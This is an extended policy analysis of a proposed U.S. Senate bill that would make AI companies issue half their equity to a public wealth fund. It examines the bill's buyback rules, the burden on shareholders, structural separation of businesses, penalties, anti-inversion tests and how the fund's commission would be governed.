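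A company could avoid the additional tax by borrowing, since a loan is not equity. The bill would therefore give AI companies a strong reason to pay for data centers with debt, which they must repay even if the business does poorly. A loan that the lender can later exchange for stock would only postpone the tax until the exchange. Trading between investors would not trigger the tax, because the company issues no new shares. An ordinary stock split would probably cost nothing either, because the government would already receive half of the new shares.

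The additional tax also covers stock that companies give their employees. Technology firms often pay staff partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares to people who stay for a set time. The company would owe the government a matching share for each share an employee received, even if it had promised that share years before the bill became law. Suppose the company with 200 shares gave its staff four. It would have to issue another four to the government, and the earlier private owners' stake would fall from 50% to 48.1%, about twice the drop to 49% that would occur without the matching shares.

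The sponsor's wording is partly justified. An annual levy of the kind Bearer-Friend and Polcz warned against would keep increasing the government's stake. At 5% of a company's equity every year, the stake would pass 50% in the fourteenth year. The additional tax does not accumulate in that way because it matches only new shares, though it is still a recurring cost.

### What happens when a company buys back shares?

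According to the American Action Forum, the government's stake would stay permanently at 50%. But it could rise well above that if a company bought back its own shares from investors, because each remaining shareholder would then own a larger percentage of the company.

Under the bill, a company that buys back shares must still count them when it calculates the tax. Suppose a company with 100 private shares buys back 20 just before it pays. Only 80 remain, but the company must still count 100 and issue 100 to the government. The government then owns 100 of 180 shares, or about 56%.

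That conflicts with the bill's main rule, under which the government "shall hold 50 percent" of the outstanding equity immediately after payment. A company with 80 private shares would need to issue only 80 to meet that target, and it cannot issue both 80 and 100. A court would probably apply the buyback rule, because judges usually prefer a specific provision to a general one and try to give every provision some effect. The Treasury could also address the conflict in its regulations, but it would have to explain why it chose to follow one sentence over the other.

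The buyback rule sensibly aims to limit how much a company can shrink the government's stake by buying back shares before the tax. Without it, a company worth $100 billion could spend $20 billion buying out favored shareholders just before the tax, and the government would get half of the remaining $80 billion business, or $40 billion instead of $50 billion. The rule raises the government's holding to about $44 billion, but the extra $4 billion comes from the shareholders who stayed, while those who sold avoid the tax entirely.

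The rule has no start date, so it could apply to buybacks from long before anyone proposed the tax. A company that had issued 200 shares over its lifetime and bought back 100 would have to count all 200, so the government would receive 200 new shares and own two thirds of the company. The drafters probably had recent buybacks in mind, but several large technology companies that have been buying back stock for years would want Congress to add a date.

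Buybacks after the initial tax could have the same effect. If a company with 100 government shares and 100 private ones buys back 20 of the private shares, the government again owns 100 of 180, and the bill doesn't require the government to return any. At a fair price, the buyback wouldn't make the public richer, because the company spends cash to reduce the share count, but it would move the government from half the votes to a majority.

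Employee stock would raise the government's percentage further. Many technology companies buy back shares to offset those they give to employees. Suppose this company buys back 20 private shares and then delivers 20 to its employees, returning the private total to 100. The delivery counts as a new issue even if the company uses the shares it bought back, so the company owes the government 20 more. The government now has 120 of 220 shares, or about 55%. After five such rounds it would have 200 of 300, or two thirds, while private owners would still have 100.

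The Fund could keep its stake at 50% by selling some of its shares in each buyback. Roll Call reported that the Fund would not be allowed to sell its stock, but the bill's text prohibits only payouts from the Fund that would require a sale.

### Who bears the cost?

The company owes the tax, but its shareholders bear the cost. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, a blog post for the Law and Political Economy Project, Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe shareholders as the people with the greatest ability to pay. That is broadly true, since the richest tenth of American households own most of the stock that Americans hold. The founders and early investors of the leading AI companies would lose the most.

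The tax would also dilute the stock that ordinary savers hold through public pension funds and 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer, because the bill exempts no shareholder. It can't dilute a billionaire's stake without also diluting that of a teachers' pension fund that owns the same class of stock.

A saver's loss would depend on how much of the large technology companies' value comes from their AI businesses. Companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40% of the S&P 500. If half of those companies' value came from AI businesses, someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index would have about $20,000 in businesses subject to the tax and would lose about $10,000. Sanders expects the Fund to pay each American about $1,000 a year. If it did, the saver would recover the loss in ten years, ignoring any growth in the shares, while someone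 with no savings would gain from the first payment.

An article in Reason (2026) argues that Sanders overlooks how much ordinary people already gain from AI. It cites a Fidelity report in which the average 401(k) balance rose 11% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. This is weak evidence about AI because the figure covers all investments in the accounts and includes money that workers and employers contributed. The average can also hide large differences between savers, and it excludes people without a 401(k). But the article is right that many Americans already own part of these companies through their retirement savings.

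Employees with stock options could lose more than half of their options' value. Suppose an engineer can make $40 by using an option to buy a share for $60 when it trades at $100. If the tax cuts the share price to $50, using the option would lose money, so the engineer would lose the whole $40, while an ordinary shareholder would lose half. The company could compensate its staff with new options, but it would owe the government a matching share each time an employee used one.

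Supporters reply that shareholders would be giving up a gain they did not fully earn. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) summarizes the argument. Like the bill's findings, it is based on the premise that AI companies would receive a windfall without some payment for the public's work. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that the public would spend nothing on its shares, whereas in President Trump's second term the government has used public money to buy stakes in more than twenty companies.

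The windfall argument is strongest against founders and early investors who still hold their shares. It is weaker against a pension fund that bought last month, because the price it paid already included the profits investors expected from AI. The seller may have kept the windfall and would owe nothing. But share prices would start to fall as soon as investors thought the bill might pass, so people who sold before the tax took effect would bear some of the loss.

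The government would pay nothing for its shares, so it could not lose a purchase price, but once it owned half of a company it would bear half of any fall in the company's value. If the Fund started at Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion and AI stocks then dropped by 50%, the public's holding would shrink by $3.5 trillion. Sanders nevertheless maintains that the public has nothing to lose. Asked what would happen if AI companies continued to make no profit, he told reporters, "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders goes further, stating that if the companies' value fell, they would bear the losses and the federal government would not.

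## What must companies with other businesses split off?

A covered company would have to give up every business except its AI business and cut most of its ties to companies outside AI. Section 4 of the U.S. Senate bill calls this "structural separation". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, would have to make each covered company finish the split within 90 days. The tax would then apply only to the company that ended up with the AI business.

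The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists the split among the three "crucial things" the bill would do. According to its summary of the bill, the split is meant to ensure that the public receives a stake "in only the AI business". Without it, a half stake in Amazon would also include a share of the company's grocery stores.

Both documents describe a rule for large companies that run AI and other businesses together. The bill's text is broader because it applies to "each applicable AI company". Anthropic has no other business to split off, but it would still have to meet the conditions on owners, directors and partners. Leddy presented the split as a way to capture domestic AI activities, but section 4 divides companies by type of business and doesn't mention where the work takes place.

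### The five conditions

| A covered company could not | Example of what would have to end |
|---|---|
| Run any business that is not an AI business | A chipmaker's sales of graphics cards for video games |
| Own equity in, lend to or otherwise finance any business other than "the" AI business | A cloud company's stake in an electric van maker |
| Belong, even in part, to an entity engaged in any other business | Amazon's stake in Anthropic |
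| Share an officer or director with an entity that is not a covered company | One person running both an AI developer and a rocket company |
| Take part in a joint venture with an entity that is not a covered company | A robot maker's joint factory with a furniture company |

The finance condition could disrupt routine dealings. A bank deposit is legally a loan to the bank, and a customer with 30 days to pay an invoice is receiving credit. Read literally, the condition would stop a covered company from keeping cash in a bank or letting a supermarket pay at the end of the month. A court would probably interpret the condition more narrowly, but the bill doesn't provide a narrower definition.

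The bill also does not make clear whether "the applicable AI trade or business" means only the company's own AI business or anybody's. This matters because AI companies finance one another on a large scale. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes from the chip designer Broadcom that cover Anthropic's chip rent. If a covered company could finance only its own business, Broadcom could not make such a deal after the split.

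The rule on officers and directors extends to "any entity" that is not a covered company, so a covered company's director could not also sit on the board of a university or a hospital. The rule allows two covered companies to share a director, but Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, already bars one person from serving as an officer or director of two competing firms. Under both rules, a director of an AI developer could also sit on the board of a robot maker that doesn't compete with it, but on few other boards.

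The joint venture condition would affect how companies pay for data centers. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build its Hyperion data center in Louisiana. The funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%. Meta's AI business would have to leave the venture or buy out the funds, unless the funds earned enough from AI data centers to be covered companies themselves.

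### Could an ordinary investor still own shares?

The ownership condition has no minimum percentage, and the bill does not define "held". If a bank bought a single Nvidia share on the stock market, Nvidia would fail the condition because it would have an owner engaged in another business, even though it had no control over the purchase.

Individuals could own both AI companies and other businesses, because a person is not an "entity" in the usual legal sense. Elon Musk, for example, could own large stakes in both a rocket company and an AI company, though he could be an officer or director of only one. But Berkshire Hathaway, which disclosed a stake in Alphabet in November 2025, is an entity that also owns insurers and a railway, so it could not keep shares in Alphabet's AI business.

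Investment funds are harder to classify. In *Higgins v. Commissioner* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a man who managed his own investments was not carrying on a business, however large they were. An index fund could argue that it too only holds investments. But *Higgins* concerned an individual's income tax deductions, and section 4 would be outside the tax code, so the FTC could take a different view. Funds that track the S&P 500 would then have to sell their shares in covered companies, which make up a large part of the index.

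A foundation that only makes grants has a better case for keeping its shares, since giving money away is not a business in the ordinary sense. Two charities hold shares in Anthropic, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes those shares on their behalf, according to Rijo. The charities could probably keep their shares if they only made grants, but a charity that also ran a hospital or a publishing house might have to sell.

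The drafters probably meant to stop a parent company from controlling an AI business, not to stop index funds from owning shares in one. Read literally, the condition would also conflict with the tax, because the federal government would own half of each company and already runs another business, the postal service. Congress could exempt small shareholders by setting a minimum stake, but the minimum would have to be low. If the condition applied only to owners with more than 50%, Amazon could keep the entire private half of its AI business.

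### Splitting Amazon

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, would form the core of the AI business. The division runs AI data centers, designs AI chips and sells access to AI models. The AI business would probably also include Amazon's robotics division, because it makes AI-guided machines for the company's warehouses, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The online store, grocery chain, delivery network and film studio would go into the non-AI business.

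Some of Amazon's older data centers might fail the equipment test. But customers often keep copies of the same data in several buildings, so splitting the cloud business building by building would be impractical, and the FTC could treat all of it as one AI business.

Amazon could not keep the AI company as a subsidiary, because Amazon would still run stores. It would have to sell the AI company or spin it off by giving the AI company's shares to Amazon's own shareholders. If the AI business and the rest of Amazon were each worth $1 trillion, an investor with 1% of Amazon would start with $20 billion in stock. After the spin-off, the investor would have $10 billion in Amazon and $10 billion in the AI company, and the tax would cut the AI holding to $5 billion. The government would own half of the AI company and none of Amazon. Selling the AI company instead would not avoid the loss, because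 buyers who expected the tax would offer about half as much.

A spin-off might also leave the parent company owing a large tax in cash. A company can normally give its shareholders the stock of a subsidiary without paying tax on the subsidiary's rise in value. But it may owe that tax if others acquire 50% or more of the subsidiary under the same plan, and the government would acquire exactly 50%. The bill doesn't exempt these splits. The Treasury could decide that the rule does not apply to shares the government takes as a tax, but if it did apply, Amazon would owe 21% of the gain.

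Amazon's investment in Anthropic raises a separate problem. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO). Amazon was expected to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, in a class of shares that generally carries no votes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). At the IPO price of $83 a share, the two stakes were together worth over $300 billion (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026).

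The part of Amazon that keeps the stores could not keep its Anthropic shares, because Anthropic would then have an owner outside AI. Amazon could transfer the shares to its new AI company, but only if the finance condition allows investments in other AI businesses. The government would then own part of Anthropic both directly and through Amazon's AI company. The tax on Anthropic would give the government 50% of Anthropic and cut Amazon's stake from 14.7% to about 7.4%. The government would also own half of the AI company holding that 7.4%, bringing its total interest in Anthropic to about 53.7%.

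If Amazon instead sold the shares to outside investors to comply with the separation rule, the buyers would become a large new group of voting shareholders in Anthropic, which would change the balance of votes. The shares convert to ordinary voting stock when Amazon sells them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

Amazon also has notes that it can exchange for more Anthropic stock, at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share. Exchanging them all would raise its stake to 23.8%. The stores could arguably keep the notes, since a lender does not own the borrower, but they could not exchange them, because the bill would forbid them from owning the stock. Being unable to exchange the notes would remove most of their value, because at the IPO price each dollar exchanged buys between $16 and $40 of stock.

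Other technology companies would face the same choice. Technopolis News reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Micron and Broadcom were among a group that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock. Microsoft could not hold its Anthropic shares through the company that sells office software, unless that company also counted as an AI business.

### Can a company separate its AI from everything else?

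Axios doubted that a large, integrated technology company could tell its AI business from the rest. It compared the task to separating online from offline business in 1998, before the two "became inextricably blurred". The required split would, for example, disrupt Musk's merger of xAI into SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026).

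SpaceX is one of the easier cases. xAI was a separate company until the merger, and building rockets has little in common with running a chatbot. Undoing the merger would be expensive and would hinder any plan to put data centers in orbit, but it would be fairly clear which assets belonged to each business.

The objection applies much better to Google Search. Search shows AI-written answers above its links, uses AI to rank pages and choose advertisements, and runs in the same data centers as Google's chatbot. Nobody could remove the AI and still have a working search engine. But the bill separates businesses rather than products, so all of Search could move to the AI company, along with the advertising that pays for it.

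That makes the split easier to carry out but weakens Sanders's reason for it. The more a company has built AI into its products, the more of its business would go to the AI company, which the government would half own, including parts that made money long before chatbots existed. Alphabet would argue instead for an AI company that held only the models and data centers and sold its services to an independent search company. If the search company negotiated a low price before the split, it would keep much of the profit from AI, and the government would have no stake in it. The bill has no rule on contracts between the two companies.

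Sanders's stated reason also does not explain why the parent must give up its shares. Alphabet could limit the tax to AI by putting its AI business in a subsidiary, giving the government half and keeping the other half. A stronger argument for the ban is that a parent would have a reason to shift profits from a subsidiary it half owned to businesses it owned outright. The ban would remove that incentive, but it would also forbid small holdings that give an investor no control.

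Past break-ups suggest that a company can be split along a disputed line if somebody supervises the split. When the government broke up AT&T, the telephone monopoly, the settlement separated local calls from long-distance service, although the two used much of the same equipment. A federal judge then oversaw disputes about what each company could do until Congress replaced the settlement in 1996. Section 4 does not set up similar supervision.

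### Ninety days

A covered company that existed when the bill became law would have 90 days from that date. If the bill had become law on the day Sanders introduced it, the deadline would have been 16 September 2026. A company established later would have 90 days from the day it met the definition, so a start-up whose AI receipts passed $200 million on 1 October would have until 30 December.

The bill's text does not clearly cover a company that already existed but was too small to qualify when the bill became law. For example, a robot maker founded in 2020 might pass $200 million in 2029. It would not have been a covered company when the bill became law, nor "established" afterward. The sponsor's summary gives such a company 90 days from when it qualifies. A court would probably agree, because otherwise the deadline would have passed years before the company qualified.

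Large companies have taken much longer than 90 days to split:

| Company | Decision to split | Split complete | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 15 May 1911 (Supreme Court ruling) | 1 December 1911 | 6½ months |
| AT&T | 8 January 1982 (settlement) | 1 January 1984 | Almost 2 years |
| eBay and PayPal | 30 September 2014 | 17 July 2015 | 9½ months |
| Hewlett-Packard | 6 October 2014 | 1 November 2015 | Almost 13 months |
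| General Electric | 9 November 2021 | 2 April 2024 | Almost 29 months |

The last three companies chose to split and had no legal deadline, so they may have taken longer than they needed. Standard Oil is better evidence because it had a court deadline. A lower court gave it 30 days, but the Supreme Court thought that too short for a business of its size and allowed at least six months. Standard Oil's task was also simpler than Amazon's would be, because it handed out shares in subsidiaries that were already separate companies. Amazon would have to divide staff, contracts, debts and patents, and prepare accounts for a company that had never existed on its own. When Congress ordered banks to separate from securities firms in 1933, it gave them a year.

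### If the split is unfinished

The tax would fall due when a company finished separating its businesses or when the 90 days ran out, whichever came first. For a company that already existed when the bill became law, finishing early would not bring the tax forward, because the tax would not take effect until the ninetieth day.

The bill does not specify what the government would own if a company missed the deadline. One sentence imposes no tax "until such separation is complete". The next imposes it at the deadline on "the separated entity", which might not exist yet. If the first sentence took precedence, Amazon could postpone the tax by not completing the split. If the second did, and Amazon had moved only some data centers into a new company by the deadline, the Treasury could take half of that company and wait for Amazon to transfer the rest.

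The Treasury could also argue that a company that misses the deadline loses its exemption and owes half of everything, including its stores. That would give Amazon a strong reason to finish the split on time, but it conflicts with the statement that the tax applies "only to the separated entity". Congress would need to choose between these outcomes, because the Treasury could not easily write a regulation that satisfied both sentences.

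The bill gives the FTC even less guidance. Under Section 4, the FTC "shall require" the split, but the section sets no fine for refusing and no procedure for approving a plan, granting more time or hearing an appeal. The bill's penalties apply to the tax and to reports about AI purchases, and it authorizes the Treasury to write regulations, not the FTC. The FTC could probably ask a federal court to order a company to comply, since existing law lets it seek injunctions under the laws it enforces. A contested case would almost certainly last longer than 90 days, and the judge would have to decide questions the bill leaves open, such as who gets a shared patent and which half must repay the old company's debts.

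## What happens if a company underpays or moves abroad?

A company that underpaid the tax would have to issue enough extra shares to give the government at least 60% of the company instead of half. One that filed no tax return would owe a flat $1 million. One that moved its legal home abroad would usually still count as American for tax purposes if the same people went on owning or running it.

These rules are all in section 3 of the Senate bill, so they would start when the tax does, 90 days after the bill became law.

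The Treasury would have a lot to do in those 90 days. The bill gives no due date for the tax return and doesn't specify how often a company must report the shares it issues to employees. It requires the Treasury secretary to write whatever rules the secretary finds "necessary or appropriate", but sets no deadline for them. Agencies normally publish a draft and take public comments before they issue a final rule, which often takes a year or more. The Treasury could issue temporary rules sooner. Its rules could fill a gap such as the missing due date, but they couldn't change a number that Congress had written into the law.

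### The 60% penalty

The penalty for underpaying is based on a recalculated tax with a target of 60%. A company with 100 shares would then owe 150 new ones instead of 100, because 150 is 60% of the resulting 250. The penalty is the recalculated tax minus the shares the company has handed over.

Suppose the company owes 100 shares and remits only 40. The penalty is 110 shares. If the company issues only those 110 in addition to the 40, the government ends up with 150 of 250 shares, or 60%. But under the bill, the penalty "shall be added to the tax", which is already 100 shares. Read literally, the company owes 210 shares in total, and the government ends up with 210 of 310, or about 68%.

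| Shares remitted, out of 100 owed | Government's stake if the penalty tops up the total | Government's stake if the penalty is added to the full tax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 99 | 60% | 60.2% |
| 40 | 60% | 67.7% |
| 0 | 60% | 71.4% |

The bill probably means for the government to hold 60%. Subtracting the shares already remitted makes sense only if the result is what the company still owes, and under the literal reading the government would not end up with 60%. The Supreme Court also held in *Commissioner v. Acker* (1959) that a taxpayer owes a penalty only if the law plainly imposes it. Still, the bill's literal wording would support the Treasury.

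Either result would give the government control. With 50% of the votes, it would need at least one other shareholder's support to win a contested vote, but with 60% it could win any vote that takes a simple majority, including most elections of directors. Some companies require two thirds of the votes to change their charters, and 68% would be enough for that too. Founders' shares with ten votes each would offer no protection, because the penalty shares would come from every class in proportion. The majority would also be permanent, because the matching shares that the company owed on later issues would bring the government's stake closer to 50% but never down to it.

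Tax penalties are normally smaller than the bill's, and companies normally pay them in money rather than by giving up control. The United States Code's *Accuracy-Related and Fraud Penalties* (2021) set the usual penalty at 20% of the missing tax for negligence and 75% for fraud. For the company that was 60 shares short, those rates would add 12 and 45 shares. Even without fraud, the bill would add 50 shares on top of the missing tax on the milder reading and 110 on the literal one.

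The penalty is also badly out of proportion to small errors. A company that owed 100 shares and remitted 99 would lose its private majority. Miscounting is a real risk because the bill's rules on buybacks conflict and it doesn't address complicated partnership interests. Under existing law, a taxpayer who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith does not owe an accuracy penalty. That exception should offer companies some protection, because the bill places its new penalty in the same section of the tax code.

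That placement also creates a loophole. The United States Code measures an underpayment against the tax shown on the taxpayer's return, not the amount paid. A company could therefore file a correct return showing 100 shares, hand over 40, and argue that it had not legally underpaid. It would still owe the other 60 shares, but the extra charge would be the ordinary one for late payment, which starts at 0.5% of the unpaid amount per month and is capped at 25%, or 15 shares in this case. A court might reject the argument because the bill's formula refers to tax "remitted", but Congress could remove the doubt by defining "underpayment".

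### The $1 million charge for not filing

Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Additions to the Tax, Additional Amounts, and Assessable Penalties*, a late filer normally owes an extra 5% of the tax for each month of delay, up to 25%. For the AI tax, the bill would replace that penalty with one of $1 million. Leddy describes the $1 million as a penalty for failing to pay the tax, but the bill applies it to failing to file a return.

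The change would greatly reduce the penalty for a large company. If a company is worth $100 billion, the government's half is worth $50 billion, and the usual penalty would be $2.5 billion after one month and $12.5 billion after five. A $1 million charge is less than 0.1% of either penalty. If the usual penalty didn't apply, neither would the higher rates for fraud, which go up to 75% of the tax.

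The charge could be severe in smaller cases. Suppose a company gives its employees stock worth $500,000 and forgets to file a return for the matching shares. It would owe the government $500,000 in stock plus a $1 million charge. The usual penalty does not apply to a late filer who had reasonable cause, but the bill has no such exception for the $1 million. A software reseller that honestly believed the tax did not cover it would still have to pay.

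A company might even pay less by filing nothing than by filing a return with a mistake in it. The accuracy penalties, including the 60% penalty, apply only to a taxpayer that has filed a return, and a return the Treasury prepares on the taxpayer's behalf does not count. A company that never filed would still owe half its shares, with no time limit on the Treasury's claim, and executives who willfully refused to file could face criminal charges under existing law. The prospect of prosecution would deter a large company much more than the $1 million.

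### Reports from business customers

The bill would also require large business customers to report what they buy, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would not have to rely on AI companies' own figures. The IRS uses employers' wage reports in the same way to check what workers declare.

According to the sponsor's summary, the duty applies to purchases of over $25 million, but the bill's text uses a figure from the tax code's test for small businesses, which started at $25 million in 2018 and rises with inflation. The IRS publishes such adjustments every year, and *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025) lists those for 2026. The accounting firm CRI (2026) gives the threshold as $31 million for 2025 and $32 million for 2026.

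A business would add up everything it bought in the four AI categories during its tax year. If a hospital chain spent $20 million on one developer's models and $15 million on another's, the $35 million total would exceed the 2026 threshold. The chain would have to report each developer's name and address and how much it spent, and send each developer a statement of the amount. The tax code's ordinary penalties for missing reports would apply. They start at a few hundred dollars per report but can reach 10% of the unreported amount if a business deliberately fails to report.

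These reports could expose a supplier that understated its AI sales. If three customers each reported buying $90 million of AI services from a company that claimed only $150 million in AI receipts, the IRS would know that the company had passed the $200 million threshold.

The reports would miss suppliers with many small customers. A company could sell $30,000 subscriptions to 10,000 businesses, earning $300 million, without appearing in any report. Consumers would not have to report anything, and government agencies probably wouldn't either, because the duty applies only to those engaged in a trade or business. The system would therefore work better on chipmakers and data center operators, which have a few very large customers, than on sellers of chatbots.

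### Moving a company's legal home

An American company can become foreign on paper by arranging for a new parent company in another country to acquire it. Its shareholders exchange their shares for shares in the parent, and its offices and staff may stay where they are. This is called an inversion. In its simplest form it already fails under American law, which treats the foreign parent as a domestic company if the old shareholders own at least 80% of it. The bill would keep that rule for other businesses and add two stricter tests for covered companies. A foreign parent would count as American if it passed either one:

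- Former owners of the AI company hold more than 50% of the parent, by votes or by value, because of their old shares.
- The group's management is primarily in the United States, and at least 25% of its employees, pay, assets or income is there too.

Any one of the four 25% measures would satisfy the second test. The Treasury would write the rules on where management is located, but those rules would have to treat a group as American-run if substantially all of its senior executives worked in the United States, whatever their titles. The sponsor's summary mentions management and continued ownership but leaves out the 25% condition.

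The summary also leaves out an exception. A parent would remain foreign under both tests if the group had "substantial business activities" in the parent's home country. The bill takes its definition from Treasury regulations in force in January 2017, which require at least 25% of the group's employees, pay, assets and income to be in that country. The group must meet all four measures, and income counts as being where the customers are. An AI company would rarely qualify in a small, low-tax country, because few could make a quarter of their sales there. The Treasury could tighten the exception by raising the percentages.

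Consider a California model developer worth $400 billion that puts itself under a Japanese parent before paying the tax.

| How it moves | Former owners' stake in the parent | Status under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| It creates an empty Japanese company as its parent | 100% | American, as under existing law |
| It merges with a Japanese company worth $200 billion | 67% | American, because the stake is above 50% |
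| It merges with one worth $600 billion, but executives and half the staff stay in California | 40% | American, because of management and staff |
| It makes the same merger, but executives in Tokyo run the group | 40% | Foreign |
| It merges with the $200 billion company, and Japan has 30% of the group's staff, pay, assets and sales | 67% | Foreign, because of the exception |

The second row shows the effect of the lower ownership limit. Under existing law, merging with a company worth just over $100 billion would bring the former owners' share below 80%, so the parent would be foreign, though the United States would still tax some of the gains from the move. Under the bill, the merger partner would have to be worth at least as much as the developer, and the executives would probably have to move abroad too.

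If a developer moved abroad, its original American corporation would normally survive as a subsidiary. The subsidiary would still be a covered company and would owe the government half of its own shares, even if the parent counted as foreign. To escape the tax entirely, the group would have to move the models, contracts and data centers out of the subsidiary. That transfer could trigger the 21% corporate income tax on the assets' rise in value, but the tax would still cost less than giving up half the company.

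Treating the parent as American also would not guarantee that the Treasury could collect the parent's shares. Like TSMC, the parent would issue its shares under foreign law, so the Treasury could penalize the group but not issue the shares itself.

### Would AI companies leave?

Phillip Magness, an economist at the libertarian Independent Institute, told The Center Square that the technology industry is highly mobile and faces intense foreign competition. He said the tax "could trigger offshoring" or leave companies that stayed at a disadvantage. In the article's opening paragraph, this became a prediction that the bill "would lead to offshoring". His comment included no estimate of how many companies would leave and did not address the bill's rules against inversions.

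He is right about the incentive. Few companies would ignore a chance to keep half of their value, and the bill's drafters evidently expected some to try. But the incentive to leave would be mostly before the first payment. A company that had already issued the government's half could not get those shares back by moving, and would avoid only the matching shares it would owe when it issued more stock. An annual tax on profits, by contrast, would renew the incentive each year.

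The rules would probably stop most American companies from moving abroad only on paper while their owners and executives stayed in the United States. Companies do respond to such rules. In April 2016, Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger that would have made it Irish, days after the Treasury tightened its regulations on inversions. The merger would also have failed the bill's ownership test, because Pfizer's shareholders would have owned about 56% of the combined company.

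The ownership and management tests don't cover a new company founded abroad, because they apply only when a foreign company acquires an American one. If two engineers in San Francisco incorporated their company in Canada from the start, there would be no acquisition and so no inversion, even if every employee worked in California. The government could then claim half the company only if courts accepted the doubtful reading that the tax covers foreign companies. Incorporating abroad costs little when a company is founded, because there is no gain to tax yet, so this is the most plausible way for the bill to drive AI companies abroad. The effect would build slowly, because today's leading developers are already American.

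Moving research overseas would not avoid the tax by itself. If an American developer opened a laboratory in London and still owned its discoveries, the government's half of the developer would include half of their value, though the United States would lose the jobs. The company would save tax only if a separate foreign firm owned the new models. The inversion rules would apply only if that firm acquired substantially all of the American corporation's property, so a developer could sell one promising project to foreign investors and keep the rest. If the investors paid a fair price, the public would lose little, because the American company would hold cash in place of the project. If the price was low, much of the project's value would escape the tax.

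Companies might also move abroad before the new rules took effect. The law that created the present inversion rules passed in October 2004 but covered deals completed after 4 March 2003, so companies could not avoid it by rushing to close a deal before it passed. Sanders's bill has no such date. The Treasury could argue that a foreign parent meeting either test on the ninetieth day would count as American no matter when the merger closed. The company would reply that the tax code had no category of covered AI companies when the deal closed, and courts are reluctant to apply a law to past transactions unless Congress clearly requires it.

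Ninety days is very little time to complete a merger worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a company could start negotiating long before the bill passed. The president can also block a foreign takeover that threatens national security. Congress could close the loophole by applying the new tests to any deal completed after the day the bill was introduced.

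## Who would run the fund, and how independent would they be?

Seven commissioners, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, would manage the Fund and vote its shares. The bill calls their agency the Independent Commission for Democratic AI and lets the President fire them only for misconduct or poor work. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for Federal Trade Commission members in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), so a President could probably fire the Fund's commissioners at will.

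### The seven seats

For each seat, a congressional leader would send the President a list of names. The President would then have 30 days to nominate someone from it.

| Seat | Qualification | Who supplies the list | Committee whose leaders must be consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | None | Senate Majority Leader | None |
| Vice-chair | None | Speaker of the House | None |
| Labor | Represents labor interests | Senate Majority Leader | Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
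| Fund management | Has managed a public pension fund, endowment, sovereign wealth fund or similar | Speaker of the House | House Ways and Means |
| AI | Has experience developing, deploying or governing AI systems | Senate Majority Leader | Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Privacy | Has experience in privacy and data protection | Speaker of the House | House Judiciary |
| Public safety | Represents public safety or national security interests | Senate Majority Leader | Senate Armed Services |

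The U.S. Senate bill sets looser qualifications for members than its sponsor's summary suggests. The summary says the AI seat is for "AI safety expertise", but under the bill an engineer who had built chatbots and never worked on safety would qualify. The summary also describes a member "representing privacy interests", but the bill requires only privacy experience, which a technology company's former privacy lawyer would have.

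The bill sets no deadline for the leaders to send their lists. A Majority Leader who opposed the law could leave four seats empty, including the chair, by sending nothing. The tax would start anyway, and the bill names nobody else to vote the shares in the meantime.

### Are the names bipartisan?

According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the President would choose the commissioners from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress". In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, University of Michigan tax scholar Avi-Yonah uses the phrase "7 bipartisan Commissioners" from Sanders's summary.

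The bill doesn't require bipartisan lists. The Majority Leader and the Speaker normally belong to the party that controls their chamber, and neither needs the other party's agreement. For five seats, they must consult a committee's chair and its ranking member, who is the committee's senior member from the minority party, but they could ignore the ranking member's advice. For the chair and vice-chair seats, they wouldn't have to consult anyone.

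If different parties controlled the two chambers, each party would write some of the lists. Republicans now control both, so if the bill were law today, President Trump would choose all seven commissioners from lists written by Republicans.

The bill's main protection for the minority party is that a President can appoint no more than four of the seven commissioners from any one party. However, the other three needn't belong to the opposing party. Sanders, for example, is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats in the Senate, and three commissioners like him could serve alongside four Democrats.

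### Terms that could all end together

Commissioners would serve five-year terms. Many federal commissions stagger terms so that one or two seats open at a time, but the bill doesn't. If all seven commissioners took office in June 2027, all seven terms would end in June 2032. A President who took office in January 2029 might appoint nobody for more than three years and then replace the whole Commission at once. Early departures would not stagger the terms, because someone who filled a vacancy would serve only the rest of the previous commissioner's term.

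The bill also doesn't specify whether commissioners can serve a second term or stay on until the Senate confirms a successor. If the Senate is slow to act in June 2032, the Commission could have no members, leaving half the votes in every covered company unused.

### Conflicts of interest

Commissioners, their spouses and their dependents could not hold "any equity or other financial interest" in a covered company. A commissioner's other stocks would go into a blind trust, in which a manager invests without telling the owner what is bought or sold. Federal ethics rules usually let officials keep diversified mutual funds, but the bill has no such exception. Read literally, it might require commissioners to sell any index fund that included Nvidia or Microsoft.

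The rules on employment are strict in some cases and lenient in others:

- **Before appointment.** Nobody who had worked for a covered company in the previous two years could be a commissioner. That would exclude a recent Amazon warehouse worker if Amazon was a covered company at the time. It might not exclude an outside member of OpenAI's board, because outside directors are not usually employees. The bill bars current directors from being commissioners, but a director could resign one day and take a seat the next.
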